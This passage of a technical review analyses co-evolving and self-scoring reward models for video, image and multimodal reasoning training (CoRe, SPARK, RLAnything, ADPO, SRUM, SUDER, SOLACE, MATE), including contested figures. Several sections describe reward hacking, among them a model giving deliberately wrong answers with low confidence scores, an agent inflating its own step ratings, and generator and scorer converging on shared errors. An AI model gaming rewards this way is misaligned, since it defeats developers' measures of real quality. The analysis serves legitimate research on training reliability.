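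### Updating the reward was not enough

Su and colleagues first tried an updated reward with the absolute target and no kernel anchor. They call this version unanchored, although their general settings include the flow-matching term. The table shows its results at two generator learning rates, with CoRe's headline result in the last row. The step counts include the first 200 steps, which trained only the head.

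| Training | Step | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| Updated reward, lower learning rate | 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 95.59 |
| Updated reward, lower learning rate | 400 | 77.78 | 65.60 | 96.59 |
| Updated reward, lower learning rate | 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 97.50 |
| Updated reward, higher learning rate | 350 | 83.72 | 62.71 | 94.57 |
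| Updated reward, higher learning rate | 450 | 16.67 | 57.61 | 97.07 |
| CoRe | 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 92.89 |

At both learning rates, the generator first made more videos with motion, then almost none. It ended with even less motion than it had under the frozen reward at step 1,000. Subject consistency rose during the collapse, as it did when Yang and colleagues froze their videos. Developers who watched only the consistency measures would have thought training was going well.

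Wan2.1 can also drift towards stillness without any preference reward. Yang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 model to imitate the 14-billion one in four denoising steps. The standard method they started from also keeps retraining a network on the small model's latest outputs. Dynamic degree fell from 0.76 after 200 updates of the small model to 0.17 after 600. They did not identify the cause, but replacing every frame of a video with the average frame lowered the large model's denoising loss, so a loss of this kind does not penalise a generated video for being still.

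In a blind study with 64 participants, a version that Yang and colleagues had modified to preserve motion received 95% of the votes for more natural motion against the collapsed model. But participants also preferred the modified version after 600 updates to the same version after 200, even though its dynamic degree had fallen from 0.99 to 0.85, so a higher dynamic degree is not necessarily better once most videos move.

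CoRe's result at step 600 looks much better than those of the collapsed runs, but its training was also shorter than that of the run with the same learning rate. CoRe's generator had received at most 300 updates by step 600. The unanchored run still had a dynamic degree of 77.78 after 200 updates, and its collapse was recorded after 550 updates. Su and colleagues report no later results for CoRe, so it is unclear from these runs whether CoRe prevents the collapse or delays it.

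### What each change contributed

A fairer comparison starts three versions from the same checkpoint, after some training with the absolute target. Su and colleagues evaluated dynamic degree on 72 videos. After another 100 steps with the absolute target, 41 moved. With the relative target, 50 moved, about as many as the original model's 49, and imaging quality was slightly better (65.9 against 64.1). The reward head learned in both versions, so the difference comes from the generator's target.

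Adding the kernel anchor raised the number of moving videos to about 60. Su and colleagues explain that the anchor pulls each generated video towards the reference for the same prompt, so the generator copies the reference's camera and object motion. This gain may come more from imitation than from the reward. Similarly, the generator trained with Adv-GRPO may have learned a stronger generator's abilities from the references.

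The extra motion came with lower subject consistency. The still videos kept their average of 0.98, while the average for moving videos fell from 0.95 to 0.90. The overall average fell from 0.959 to about 0.913. Having ten more moving videos would have lowered it only to 0.955 if moving videos had still averaged 0.95, so the moving videos themselves also changed more from frame to frame. Larger movements would have this effect even in good videos, but so would a subject that changes shape as it moves, and the measure cannot distinguish between the two.

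The test of averaged weights used the absolute target and different training data, pairs chosen for their motion. After 100 steps, dynamic degree was 58.33 with averaging and 47.22 without it, so averaging slowed the decline but did not stop it. Training on these pairs apparently made the loss of motion worse, since the original data gave 77.78 at the same step without averaging.

No run removes the worse reference videos from the head's loss, so their benefit is untested. More importantly, no run combines a frozen reward with the relative target and the kernel anchor. CoRe differs from the frozen-reward run in all three parts, so updating the reward may not be necessary, and the unanchored runs show that it is not sufficient.

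Su and colleagues also use the scores and features as evidence. With the frozen reward, the score gap between generated and reference videos grew during training, while with CoRe it stayed near zero and the features of the two groups overlapped. But the relative target trains the generator to close the score gap, and the kernel anchor trains it to match the features. A head that barely separated the two groups would also give them similar scores, and they say that theirs separated them only weakly.

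These comparisons appear to come from single runs. Yang and colleagues trained each of their main methods three times, and the dynamic degree of their standard method after 200 updates had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across those runs, so differences of 10 or 15 points between CoRe's variants could be partly due to chance.

### Conflicting figures for CoRe

The paper gives different results for the same checkpoints. For CoRe at step 600, the main table lists a dynamic degree of 86.72, while the appendix lists 81.9 or 84.7, depending on the strength of the kernel anchor. The appendix figures are more credible because they correspond to 59 and 61 moving videos out of 72, while no whole number of videos gives 86.72. The subject consistency of about 0.913 calculated above also matches the appendix (0.912 and 0.914) rather than the main table (92.89). The early peaks of 83.72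 and 89.67 in the unanchored runs don't correspond to whole numbers of videos either, so their exact height is uncertain.

Whether CoRe improves on the original model overall depends on which figures are used. Su and colleagues report an average of 84.05 across six quality measures for CoRe, compared with 81.38 for the original model. The same average calculated from the appendix figures is 81.0 with the stronger kernel anchor and 81.4 with the weaker one, so by these figures CoRe is no better than the original model. Motion increases, but imaging quality falls from 67.9 to about 61 and aesthetic quality does not improve.

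Two tables give different scores for the frozen reward at step 500. The first lists a dynamic degree of 54.17 and an imaging quality of 67.07, while the second lists a dynamic degree of 67.06 and an imaging quality of 60.01. The appendix matches the second table except that its dynamic degree is 68.1. The scores probably come from two runs, one that lost motion first and one that lost picture quality first. The second run's six-measure average is 80.60, less than a point below CoRe's average in the appendix. CoRe's advantage over the frozen reward is much clearer in motion than in overall quality.

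### The training videos and the benchmark

The pairs come from a dataset of generated videos, although Su and colleagues describe their reference videos as real. In *VideoDPO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated four videos for each of 10,000 prompts, scored them automatically and kept the best and the worst. They used older generators with VBench totals between 79 and 81, compared with 84 for the original Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B. An anchor that pulls Wan2.1 towards such videos could lower its picture quality. Su and colleagues link part of the fall in imaging quality to the look of the training videos.

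The automatic score also overlaps with VBench. It combines subject consistency, smoothness, flicker, imaging quality, aesthetic quality and dynamic degree, all calculated with models that VBench also uses, and gives a small weight to how well the video matches its text. CoRe's reward head learned from this score's rankings, so VBench is not a fully held-out test of CoRe. Su and colleagues did not ask people to compare the videos.

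On the full VBench benchmark, the total rose modestly, from 83.96 to 84.92. The quality score rose from 84.92 to 85.40, and the semantic score, which measures how well videos follow their prompts, rose from 80.10 to 82.20. According to *M4V* (2025), the total is four fifths of the quality score plus one fifth of the semantic score. By that formula, CoRe's total would be 84.76 instead of 84.92, just below the 84.78 of SIPO, a preference-training method applied to the same generator. The official quality score also gives dynamic degree half the weight of the other measures, so a gain in motion counts for less there than in the six-measure average.

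The evidence of improvement is stronger for prompt following. On VBench-2.0, a newer benchmark, the controllability score rose from 33.8 to 38.3, more than four points above any other method in the comparison. The original model often left out one of two requested objects or ignored their arrangement, and CoRe corrected this in the examples Su and colleagues show. Training took about two hours on four H100 GPUs, so repeating it with a frozen head and the same anchors would take little compute.

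## How do multimodal language models learn to answer and to judge together?

A generated picture of a bicycle has no known solution to check it against, but a multimodal language model writes text about images, and a program can often check that text. For example, the program can compare the model's answer to a geometry problem with the known solution. These checks let a judge (a multimodal language model used as a reward model) learn from the policy's latest answers without reference pictures or human votes. In some designs the judge's verdicts become part of the policy's reward, while in others they only provide extra training data.

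### How SPARK reuses its answers

In *SPARK*, Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025) train a single network to answer questions and to judge answers. They start from about 19,000 questions with images and known solutions. The network writes several answers to each question, and a simple rule gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the solution and 0 to the others. If four answers to a geometry problem are 24, 24, 30 and 18, and the solution is 24, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and GRPO reinforces the two correct answers.

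SPARK turns the answers, which most methods would now discard, into three kinds of training data for the same network. With pointwise data, the network judges whether a single answer is correct. With pairwise data, it chooses the better of two answers, such as 24 and 30. With reflection data, it is given a wrong answer and writes a corrected solution. None of this needs human labels, because the rule has already marked every answer. The data also change with the policy, because they contain its current mistakes.

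After training, the network can use both skills on a new question. It writes an answer and judges it. If it judges the answer wrong, it writes another, and continues until it accepts one.

### Where the gain comes from

Liu and colleagues compared SPARK with three simpler methods for training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Policy-only training used GRPO to improve answers, reward-only training used it to improve judging, and a third variant combined the answering and judging data. SPARK adds the reflection data and draws its judging data from the current policy.

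| Training | Reasoning (seven benchmarks) | Judging (average) | Judging maths answers (VL-RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 | 35.5 |
| Policy-only | 55.2 | 50.0 | 62.1 |
| Reward-only | 53.7 | 51.0 | 62.7 |
| Policy and reward data | 56.5 | 52.7 | 63.9 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 | 65.1 |

Ordinary training on correct answers accounts for 6.1 of SPARK's 9.7-point gain in reasoning. SPARK's score of 58.8 also appears to include the judge-and-revise procedure, which Liu and colleagues describe as part of SPARK's evaluation. The same procedure raised the policy-only model from 55.2 to 56.6, which leaves 2.2 points for the recycled data. Without a score for SPARK's unrevised answers, we can't tell whether those 2.2 points come from better first answers or better revision.

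Having the untrained model judge and revise its own answers lowered its score from 49.1 to 39.9. To see how this can happen, suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. Its judge wrongly rejects 20 of the correct answers, and revision spoils 12 of them. The judge also rejects 25 wrong answers, but revision fixes only 4, so the model ends with 42 correct answers. Self-correction helps only when revision fixes more answers than it spoils, which depends on both the judge's accuracy and the quality of the revisions.

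### The judge does not affect SPARK's reward

Liu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a more accurate judge gives the policy better gradients, and the improved policy then produces better answers for the judge to learn from. But their formula for the policy's objective is

E[R(q, o)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R(q, o) is the rule's 0 or 1 for answer o to question q. The judge's verdict does not appear in it. If the judge suddenly became perfect, the same answers would still get the same rewards. The policy changes the judge's training data, but the judge has no direct influence on the policy's reward.

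During training, the judge can help the policy only through shared weights. For example, learning to spot an arithmetic error may change the network in ways that also help it avoid making one. *StructReward* (2026), a later method for multimodal reasoning, describes its recycling as additional supervised training of the policy, not as the training of a separate reward model.

There is evidence that learning to judge answers also improves a model's own answers. Reward-only training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning score from 49.1 to 53.7, about three quarters of the gain from policy-only training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly reports that language models rewarded only for self-verification produced answers about as good as those from ordinary answer training.

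Transfer also works in the other direction, from answering to judging. Policy-only training raised the score for judging maths answers from 35.5 to 62.1, almost as much as training on judging did. However, each test item asks which of two answers is better, so guessing would score about 50. The model started below that, so some of the gain may come from learning to give a usable verdict.

### When answering and judging interfere

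Sharing weights can also hurt performance. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, tested SPARK-style recycling on a 3-billion-parameter language model that writes programs, using unit tests in place of known solutions. After five rounds, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.0822, about 34 times that of a model trained with GRPO alone. It solved 77.1% of unfamiliar problems on the first attempt, while the GRPO model and the original both solved 79.6%. After a sixth round, its success rate on the training problems rose further to 69.6%, but it still did worse than the original on unfamiliar ones.

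The difference between 77.1% and 79.6% is about four of the 164 test problems, in a single run, so the evidence is stronger for drift than for lower accuracy. Batjargal and Tomuro gave reflection 20 times the weight of pairwise comparison and left out pointwise judging. The recycled data added training steps that the GRPO model did not receive, so extra training may explain some of the drift.

In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language model to write an answer followed by a score for it between 0 and 1. The model gets one reward for a correct answer and another for a score that properly ranks the answer against better or worse answers in the same group.

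When Qiu and colleagues added the reward for correct answers to the reward for ranking answers properly, the model learned to give obviously wrong answers with very low scores. Suppose a genuine attempt at a hard question is correct 40% of the time and the model ranks it properly half the time. It earns 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 on average. An obviously wrong answer with a low score earns 0 + 1 = 1, as long as the group also contains a correct answer with a higher score.

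Their method, ADPO, prevents this by calculating separate advantages for the answer and the score, so the answer's reward changes only the probabilities of the answer's words and the score's reward changes only the probability of the score. ADPO also rewards the model for ranking answers correctly, because an earlier version checked each score against a fixed threshold and made the scores useless. Most answers were correct, so a high score was usually right, and within 17 steps the model gave nearly every answer a score of 1.

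On MathVista, a set of maths questions about images, ADPO's single answers were about as accurate as those from ordinary GRPO (62.4% and 62.2%). The benefit came from choosing among several answers. With eight attempts per question, picking the answer that ADPO's judge scored highest gave 65.0%, while a majority vote over the GRPO model's answers gave 62.9%. On this benchmark, the judge worked well only on its own policy's answers. When Qiu and colleagues used it to choose among the GRPO model's eight answers, accuracy was 60.5%, lower than for that model's single answers.

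*Measure Twice, Click Once* (2026) also keeps the rewards separate. It trains a proposer to locate items on a screen and a critic to judge the proposals, and changes the balance between their rewards as training progresses.

Separate weights can reduce the interference further. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) adds two small sets of weights, called adapters, to one frozen vision-language model. Only the policy's adapter is trained, so the judge is a fixed reward model even though it shares most of its weights with the policy. Batjargal and Tomuro also recommend separate adapters for code, but with a judge that keeps learning.

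### RLAnything adds the judge to the reward

In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a separate judge whose verdicts affect the policy's reward. In their multimodal experiment, the policy operates a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. At the end of a task, a human-written script checks the result and returns an outcome O, 1 for success and −1 for failure. A run can last 30 steps in training, so this single number gives little information about which steps helped.

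The judge therefore evaluates every step. It starts from the same model as the policy, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. It sees a summary of the earlier actions, the two latest screenshots and the action between them. It then votes m = 3 times, with 1 for a helpful step and −1 for an error or no progress. If Sⱼ is vote j, the policy's reward for the step is

R = O + (λ/m) Σ Sⱼ.

By default, λ is 1. The judge receives a reward of R · Sⱼ for each vote, which is positive when the vote has the same sign as R.

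The weight λ determines whether the judge can override the outcome. The average vote lies between −1 and 1, so R is at least 1 − λ in a successful run and at most λ − 1 in a failed one. When λ = 1, both limits are zero. Three unfavourable votes can cancel a success but cannot turn it into a negative reward, and three favourable votes can cancel a failure but cannot make it positive. With λ above 1, the sign can change:

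| Favourable votes | Success, λ = 1 | Failure, λ = 1 | Success, λ = 4 | Failure, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 2.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 of 3 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.67 | −1.33 | −0.33 | −2.33 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | −2.00 | −3.00 | −5.00 |

This also changes what the judge learns. Suppose a run succeeds, but only one of the three votes on a step is favourable. With λ = 1, R is 0.67, so the favourable vote earns 0.67 and the other two earn −0.67, which means the outcome corrects the majority. With λ = 4, R is −0.33 and the two unfavourable votes earn the higher reward. The judge then learns from its own majority, much like the self-confirming scorer in the earlier colour example.

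Wang and colleagues tested λ = 4 instead of 1 in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, separately for the judge and the policy. With the larger λ, the judge predicted outcomes less well (60.2% against 62.4%) but agreed more often with a stronger model about individual steps (57.4% against 55.5%). In the policy's reward, the larger λ lowered accuracy only from 54.1% to 53.3%. These runs lasted 100 training steps, so they don't rule out greater harm in longer ones.

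With λ = 1, the judge's training depends on the outcome even more than is apparent from the formula. RLAnything standardises the rewards of the three votes on each step, as GRPO does for a group of answers. This removes the size of R and keeps only its sign, which matches the outcome whenever the votes disagree. If all three votes agree, their rewards are equal and the judge learns nothing from that step. The judge therefore learns to favour steps that tend to lead to success, which makes it close to a critic.

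By the same reasoning, λ = 1/4 should train the judge in the same way as λ = 1. The judge predicted outcomes about equally well with both settings (62.5% accuracy with λ = 1/4 and 62.4% with λ = 1), but its step accuracy was lower with λ = 1/4 (51.8% against 55.5%). Chance or a detail of the implementation may explain the difference.

Training also standardises the policy's rewards across runs of the same task at the same step. Suppose all eight runs succeed, and at step 5 the judge gives three favourable votes in each of six runs and none in the other two. The rewards are 2 and 0, so the advantages are about 0.58 and −1.73. Training then makes the two actions with no favourable votes less likely, even though both led to success. With outcome rewards alone, all eight advantages would be zero. On tasks that the policy always solves or always fails, the direction of its update therefore depends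 entirely on the judge.

### What co-training added on OSWorld

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real computer programs. They also had a language model adjust the training tasks, guided by the judge's comments. The language model made a task harder if the policy succeeded on more than 80% of its attempts, and easier if the policy succeeded on fewer than 20%. In one spreadsheet task, added tips raised the success rate from 0 to 12.5%.

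Adapting the tasks is meant to help the judge too. If almost every run fails, the judge can do well by rejecting every step, so it learns little about recognising good ones. The table shows how much each component added.

| What changed in training | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Judge's step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | 40.4 | 16.1 | 86.0 |
| Policy, with a fixed judge | 48.3 | 19.8 | 86.0 |
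| Policy and judge | 49.6 | 20.0 | 88.7 |
| Policy, judge and tasks | 52.1 | 21.3 | 91.3 |

Most of the improvement came with a fixed judge. Co-training the judge added 1.3 points, or about three tasks, on the 230 familiar tasks, which appear to be the ones the policy trained on. On the 139 unfamiliar tasks, it added 0.2 points, which is less than one task.

Adapting the tasks as well added another 2.5 and 1.3 points. No run adapted the tasks while keeping the judge frozen, so we don't know whether those gains required co-training the judge.

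The judge improved more clearly. Its step accuracy measures how often it agrees with the majority verdict of a larger model from the same family, not with human labels. The pattern was similar when a model from another family provided the labels, with scores of 83.4, 86.2 and 89.9.

In the text game, co-training the judge helped the policy more, by 4.5 points on familiar tasks and 2.5 on unfamiliar ones. The judge's step accuracy started at only 47.0% there, compared with 86.0% on OSWorld, so it had much more room to improve.

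Wang and colleagues also trained a policy using only the optimised judge's step scores, and it did better than a policy trained only on outcomes. However, the judge had already learned from outcomes, so the policy still depended on them indirectly. If this works more broadly, developers could train on tasks that have no checking script.

### What happens with a weaker anchor

Known solutions and checking scripts are reliable evidence of correctness, but only for the parts of a response they check. SPARK's rule compares final answers, so a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct and enters the judging data as a good answer.

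The scores added to an anchor can also outweigh it. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a text-only agent rates each of its own steps as 0.1, 0 or −0.1, and the sum becomes part of its reward. WebShop, a simulated online shop, allows up to 15 steps, so favourable ratings can add up to 1.5, more than the reward of 1 for completing the task. The same training changes the ratings, so the agent can gain reward by rating itself more generously.

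The agent's success rate depended heavily on when its own ratings counted toward the reward. It succeeded on 39.7% of the tasks when the ratings counted fully from the beginning, and on 49.2% when it used them only to guide its actions and not as a reward. The best result, 56.3%, came from training on the environment's reward alone for 40 steps, then adding the ratings and phasing them out between steps 70 and 80, after which the agent again learned from the environment alone.

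Some methods don't use a known solution. Instead, a model can write several answers and treat the most common one as correct. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified version in which each question has one correct answer and one incorrect one. In this version, training pushes the model towards always being right if it is right more than half the time, and towards always being wrong if it is right less than half the time.

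Co-RL instead trains two models, each on the other's majority answer. In the same simplified setting, both become correct if their initial chances of being right add up to more than 1. If one model starts out right 90% of the time and the other 20%, both become correct, but if the better model starts at 70%, the sum is only 0.9 and both end up wrong. The second model is partly independent of the first, but it isn't a true anchor because it is also trained on the first model's answers.

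Yang and colleagues tested this on vision-language models. On one dataset, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers (self-voting) lowered its average over four benchmarks from 51.9 to 48.0, while training it with a model from another family (Co-RL) raised the average to 54.4. But self-voting did slightly better than Co-RL in two of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

### Why images are harder

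Most qualities that matter in a generated image have no checkable answer. A program can count objects or read text in a picture, but no rule can decide whether a bicycle looks natural or a video moves convincingly. Majority voting doesn't solve this either, because it depends on matching answers. That is easy with numbers, but two good pictures of a bicycle may have almost nothing in common.

Developers could replace O in RLAnything's formula with a frozen preference model's score. With a suitable scale and λ = 1, the judge still couldn't reverse that score. But it also couldn't correct the preference model's mistakes and would learn them, just as TDM-R1's surrogate learns the errors of its object counter. Reference pictures can correct some of those mistakes, but using them rewards resemblance to a particular set of images, which people may not prefer. In SPARK and RLAnything, a rule or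 script already defines success, so the judge only has to predict it. A co-evolving reward model for images also has to learn what success means, often from incomplete or biased evidence.

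## What happens when one model both makes the images and scores them?

A unified multimodal model can generate images and answer questions about them, so it can also judge its own images. In self-scoring, that judgement determines the reward. SPARK's network also judged its own answers, but its reward was based on known solutions.

Self-scoring relies on the model being better at judging images than at making them. *SRUM* (Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a unified model can often tell that an image does not match its prompt even when it cannot generate one that does. The model can notice that a door is red instead of blue by checking one property, but to draw the picture correctly it has to get every property right at once. Training the model on its own scores could therefore help it apply some of its understanding when it generates images.

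The judgement depends on how the question is worded, though. In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the unified model BAGEL a generated image of a hand holding scissors, with the shadow in the wrong place. BAGEL approved the image when asked whether it matched its prompt, but found the misplaced shadow when told that the image contained mistakes. A fair test would also need correct images, because a model told to expect a mistake might report one even if there is none. AlphaGRPO itself takes its reward from a separate multimodal model.

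### SRUM scores its images before training

In SRUM, the model generates images for a set of prompts. Its understanding side then scores each image's overall layout and gives each marked region a score between −1 and 1 for relevance and quality. For BAGEL, a separate segmentation network proposes the regions.

The generator then trains on its own images, and the scores determine how much each region counts. If α is the layout score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and R is the region's score, the weight on the generator's error in that region is

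αR + 0.5.

Suppose a picture of the red bicycle and blue door has a good layout (α = 0.9), but the door came out red. If the bicycle scores 0.9 and the door −0.8, their weights are 1.31 and −0.22. The generator learns to reproduce the bicycle and avoid the red door. The weight is negative only when αR is below −0.5, so the generator still learns to reproduce regions with milder faults.

SRUM's understanding side is frozen and scores every image before training starts, so the reward is fixed even though it comes from the model itself. This also limits reward hacking, because the generator never receives scores for its new images and cannot search for ones that the scorer overrates. However, it still learns any errors in the original scores.

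On T2I-CompBench, a test of prompts that combine several objects and properties, SRUM raised BAGEL's score from 82.2 to 86.6. When BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before drawing, SRUM raised the score from 84.5 to 88.4. The paper's headline gain, from 82.2 to 88.4, compares the original model without reasoning to the trained model with reasoning.

Another multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL, gave these scores. Older automatic metrics show smaller gains, about 2.5 points on average without reasoning, and no category of GenEval rose by more than two points. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the older metrics' difficulty with complex prompts, but Qwen2.5-VL may also overstate the improvement. Part of the benefit came from simply training on self-generated images. On a test of prompts that require reasoning, fine-tuning BAGEL on the same images without scores raised its result from 43.8 to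 45.4, while SRUM raised it to 46.8.

### Scorers that keep learning

In *Ask, Solve, Generate*, Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026) freeze a unified model and add three adapters. The Proposer writes questions about images, the Solver answers them, and the Generator makes new images. They train on 10,000 images without captions or labels.

The Proposer and Solver learn in three of every five training steps. The Solver answers a question under seven differently worded instructions and is rewarded for agreeing with its most common answer. The Proposer gets a higher reward for questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. In the other two steps, the Solver captions a photograph and the Generator makes three images from the caption. The Solver then answers the same questions about the photograph and each image, and the reward for an image is higher if the answers match. Smaller reward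 terms compare captions and encourage variety, and KL penalties limit how far the adapters drift.

The Solver learns throughout training, so the reward changes too. But the Generator has its own adapter, and updating that adapter doesn't change the Solver. In CoRe, by contrast, each generator update also changed the features that the reward head used.

SUDER has no such separation. In this method, which Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, introduced, the same weights generate and score. If the model makes image Y from a prompt X with n tokens, the reward is

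R(Y) = (1/n) log π(X | Y).

This score is the average log-probability that the current model assigns to the prompt's tokens given the image. Suppose the bicycle prompt has eight tokens, and the model assigns "blue" a probability of 0.6 when the door is blue but 0.05 when it is red. If the other tokens have the same probabilities for both images, the correct image scores higher by (log 12)/8, or about 0.31.

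SUDER also trains the model to describe images. A description gets a higher reward if it makes the model more likely to generate the original image. In both directions, the model produces several outputs and learns to prefer the one with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. The main results come from a version with no KL penalty. For Janus-Pro-7B, the paper reports gains of 5% on GenEval and 11.7% on T2I-CompBench. SUDER used T2I-CompBench's training prompts.

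A generator can score its own images even if it has no image-understanding component. SOLACE, from Kim and Cho's *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026), does this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It adds known noise to a finished latent and measures how accurately the current generator predicts that noise. The reward, which Kim and Cho call self-confidence, is the negative logarithm of the squared error, averaged over several noise levels, so halving the squared error adds about 0.69. In their test, images made with more denoising steps and with guidance looked better and had higher self-confidence.

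SOLACE raised the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.71 and text accuracy from 0.61 to 0.67. Scores from preference models barely changed. PickScore, for example, went from 22.34 to 22.41. Kim and Cho acknowledge that self-confidence is not closely aligned with human preference.

### MATE changes the inputs but not the scorer

*Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (Zhou, Gan and Wang, 2026) presents a method called MATE. The two sides of a unified model supply difficult inputs for each other, but a frozen outside model, UnifiedReward, does most of the scoring.

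In MATE, the understanding side writes four descriptions of an image. MATE keeps those that UnifiedReward scores above 0.5 for matching the image. The generation side makes eight images from each remaining description, and UnifiedReward scores them, with a small bonus for similarity to the original image. MATE selects the description with the lowest average score and uses its eight images for a GRPO update. It also runs the procedure in reverse, starting from a text and training the understanding side. The selected descriptions and images become the starting points for the next epoch.

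The training inputs therefore change with the model's current weaknesses, but a given image-text pair gets the same score in every epoch. The table compares this method with the self-scoring methods.

| Method | What scores the images | Does the scorer change? | Model trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRUM | The model's own understanding side, frozen | No | BAGEL | T2I-CompBench from 82.2 to 86.6 |
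| Ask, Solve, Generate | The current Solver | Yes, when the Solver learns | BAGEL | GenEval from 82 to 85 |
| SUDER | The current model | Yes, with every update | Janus-Pro-7B | GenEval up 5% |
| SOLACE | The current generator | Yes, with every update | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval from 65 to 71 |
| MATE | A frozen outside model | No | Janus-Pro-1B | GenEval from 74.4 to 76.8 |

Like all the paper's results, MATE's 2.4-point gain comes from a single training run, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution about GenEval differences of less than a point. Much of the gain seems to come from ordinary training against UnifiedReward. The average of GenEval and DPG-Bench rose from 78.3 to 80.3 with the full method, and to 79.5 when the inputs stayed fixed and MATE selected the highest-scoring candidates instead of the hardest.

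The outside check on candidates also helped, as the average fell to 79.3 without it. An incorrect image description can look like a difficult input, and MATE would then carry the mistake into the next epoch.

### Agreement without accuracy

When one model generates and scores, its two sides can come to share an error. A simple example shows how their agreement can rise while the images get worse. Suppose every door is either red or blue. The generator paints the requested colour with probability a, and the scorer names the colour in the picture correctly with probability b. The scorer recovers the prompt if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

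A = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

A equals 1 if the generator and scorer are both always right, but also if both are always wrong and their errors match. For example, the generator may paint a red door when the prompt asks for a blue one, and the scorer, using the same wrong meaning of "blue", may call the door blue.

The outcome depends on whether the scorer is also learning. The slope of A with respect to a is 2b − 1, so if the scorer is frozen and right more than half the time, the generator learns the correct colour however badly it starts. If both learn from agreement at the same rate, they end up right only when a + b starts above 1, the same condition as for the two models in Co-RL.

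For example, suppose the generator starts out right 20% of the time and the scorer 70%, so they agree 38% of the time. With a frozen scorer, the generator learns to be right every time, and agreement rises to 70%. If both learn, they end up wrong every time, but agreement rises to 100%, so the worse outcome earns a higher reward.

SUDER's two rewards have this structure, since each side gets a higher reward when the other can recover the original input from its output. Pretraining normally makes both sides right about common colours, so a complete swap is unlikely. The risk is greater for properties that the generator usually gets wrong and the understanding side only sometimes recognises.

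Ask, Solve, Generate is open to a different error because its Solver learns from its own majority answer, so a wrong answer earns the full reward if the Solver gives it consistently. If the Solver always counts a bicycle's reflection as a second bicycle, it will answer "two" for both the photograph and the generated copy, and the copy will score as accurate.

SOLACE can give a blank image a very high reward even when the generator interprets the image correctly. If the generator can recognise that a latent is completely flat, it can subtract the flat part from the noisy mixture and recover the noise exactly. Kim and Cho saw training collapse into blank or textureless images when they trained on too many of the denoising steps or generated the candidates without guidance. They avoided this by training on only the last 60% of the steps.

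### Tests for shared errors

Thawkar and colleagues compared the Solver's rewards with GenEval scores at several checkpoints. Rewards and scores rose together, most clearly for the reward based on matching answers. GenEval uses an object detector, so it would catch some of the errors that the Solver and Generator share. But any two measures that improve during training will rise together, so the correlation does not show that the Solver can tell good images from bad ones at a given checkpoint.

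The Solver answered some questions consistently but wrongly. Agreement across the seven instructions could not distinguish these answers from consistently correct ones. The Solver's uncertainty about individual tokens was noticeably higher for the wrong answers. The method uses this uncertainty to choose questions but does not lower the reward for a consistent wrong answer.

Real photographs are a partial anchor because they determine what the questions and captions are about. When Thawkar and colleagues replaced them with the model's own images, the unified model BLIP3o's GenEval score rose from 84 to only 85, compared with 87 using real photographs. Updating all the weights instead of the adapters lowered the score to 83. Full updates may be riskier when the reward is internal, but they may also have needed different training settings.

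A test by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to looking for a private code. They had each model describe an image, generate a new image from the description, and repeat this eight times. Separate frozen encoders then measured how much the content had changed. Higher similarity means less change:

| Janus-Pro-1B | Image similarity after eight rounds | Text similarity after eight rounds | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
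| Original model | 0.779 | 0.686 | 74.4 |
| SUDER | 0.745 | 0.709 | 74.3 |
| MATE | 0.824 | 0.783 | 76.8 |

After SUDER training, the descriptions stayed more consistent than the original model's, but the images drifted further and GenEval did not improve. A shared error could produce this pattern. The evidence is weak because the test used only 32 starting images and a new implementation of SUDER on a smaller model than the SUDER paper used. MATE's result is also not fully independent, since its small similarity bonus uses the same kind of encoder.

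For SRUM, Jin and colleagues compared two scorers' judgements with those of the outside model they used for evaluation. The correlation was 0.58 for BAGEL's own understanding side and 0.43 for an external scorer, so sharing a network with the generator did not make the scorer less accurate overall in this case. An average correlation could still hide particular faults that BAGEL makes when generating images and misses when scoring them.

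Language models show such a blind spot. *RADAR* (2025) reports that an evaluator is less likely to label an answer unsafe if the answer comes from its own model family. According to *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (2026), earlier work showed that repeated self-evaluation can amplify biases, but only for a single model working with text.

### The case for self-scoring

Self-scoring needs no human labels or separate reward model. *Ask, Solve, Generate* trained a model on unlabelled images, and BAGEL could score 6,000 of its own images for SRUM in under four GPU-hours. Developers can therefore use self-scoring for kinds of images that no preference dataset covers.

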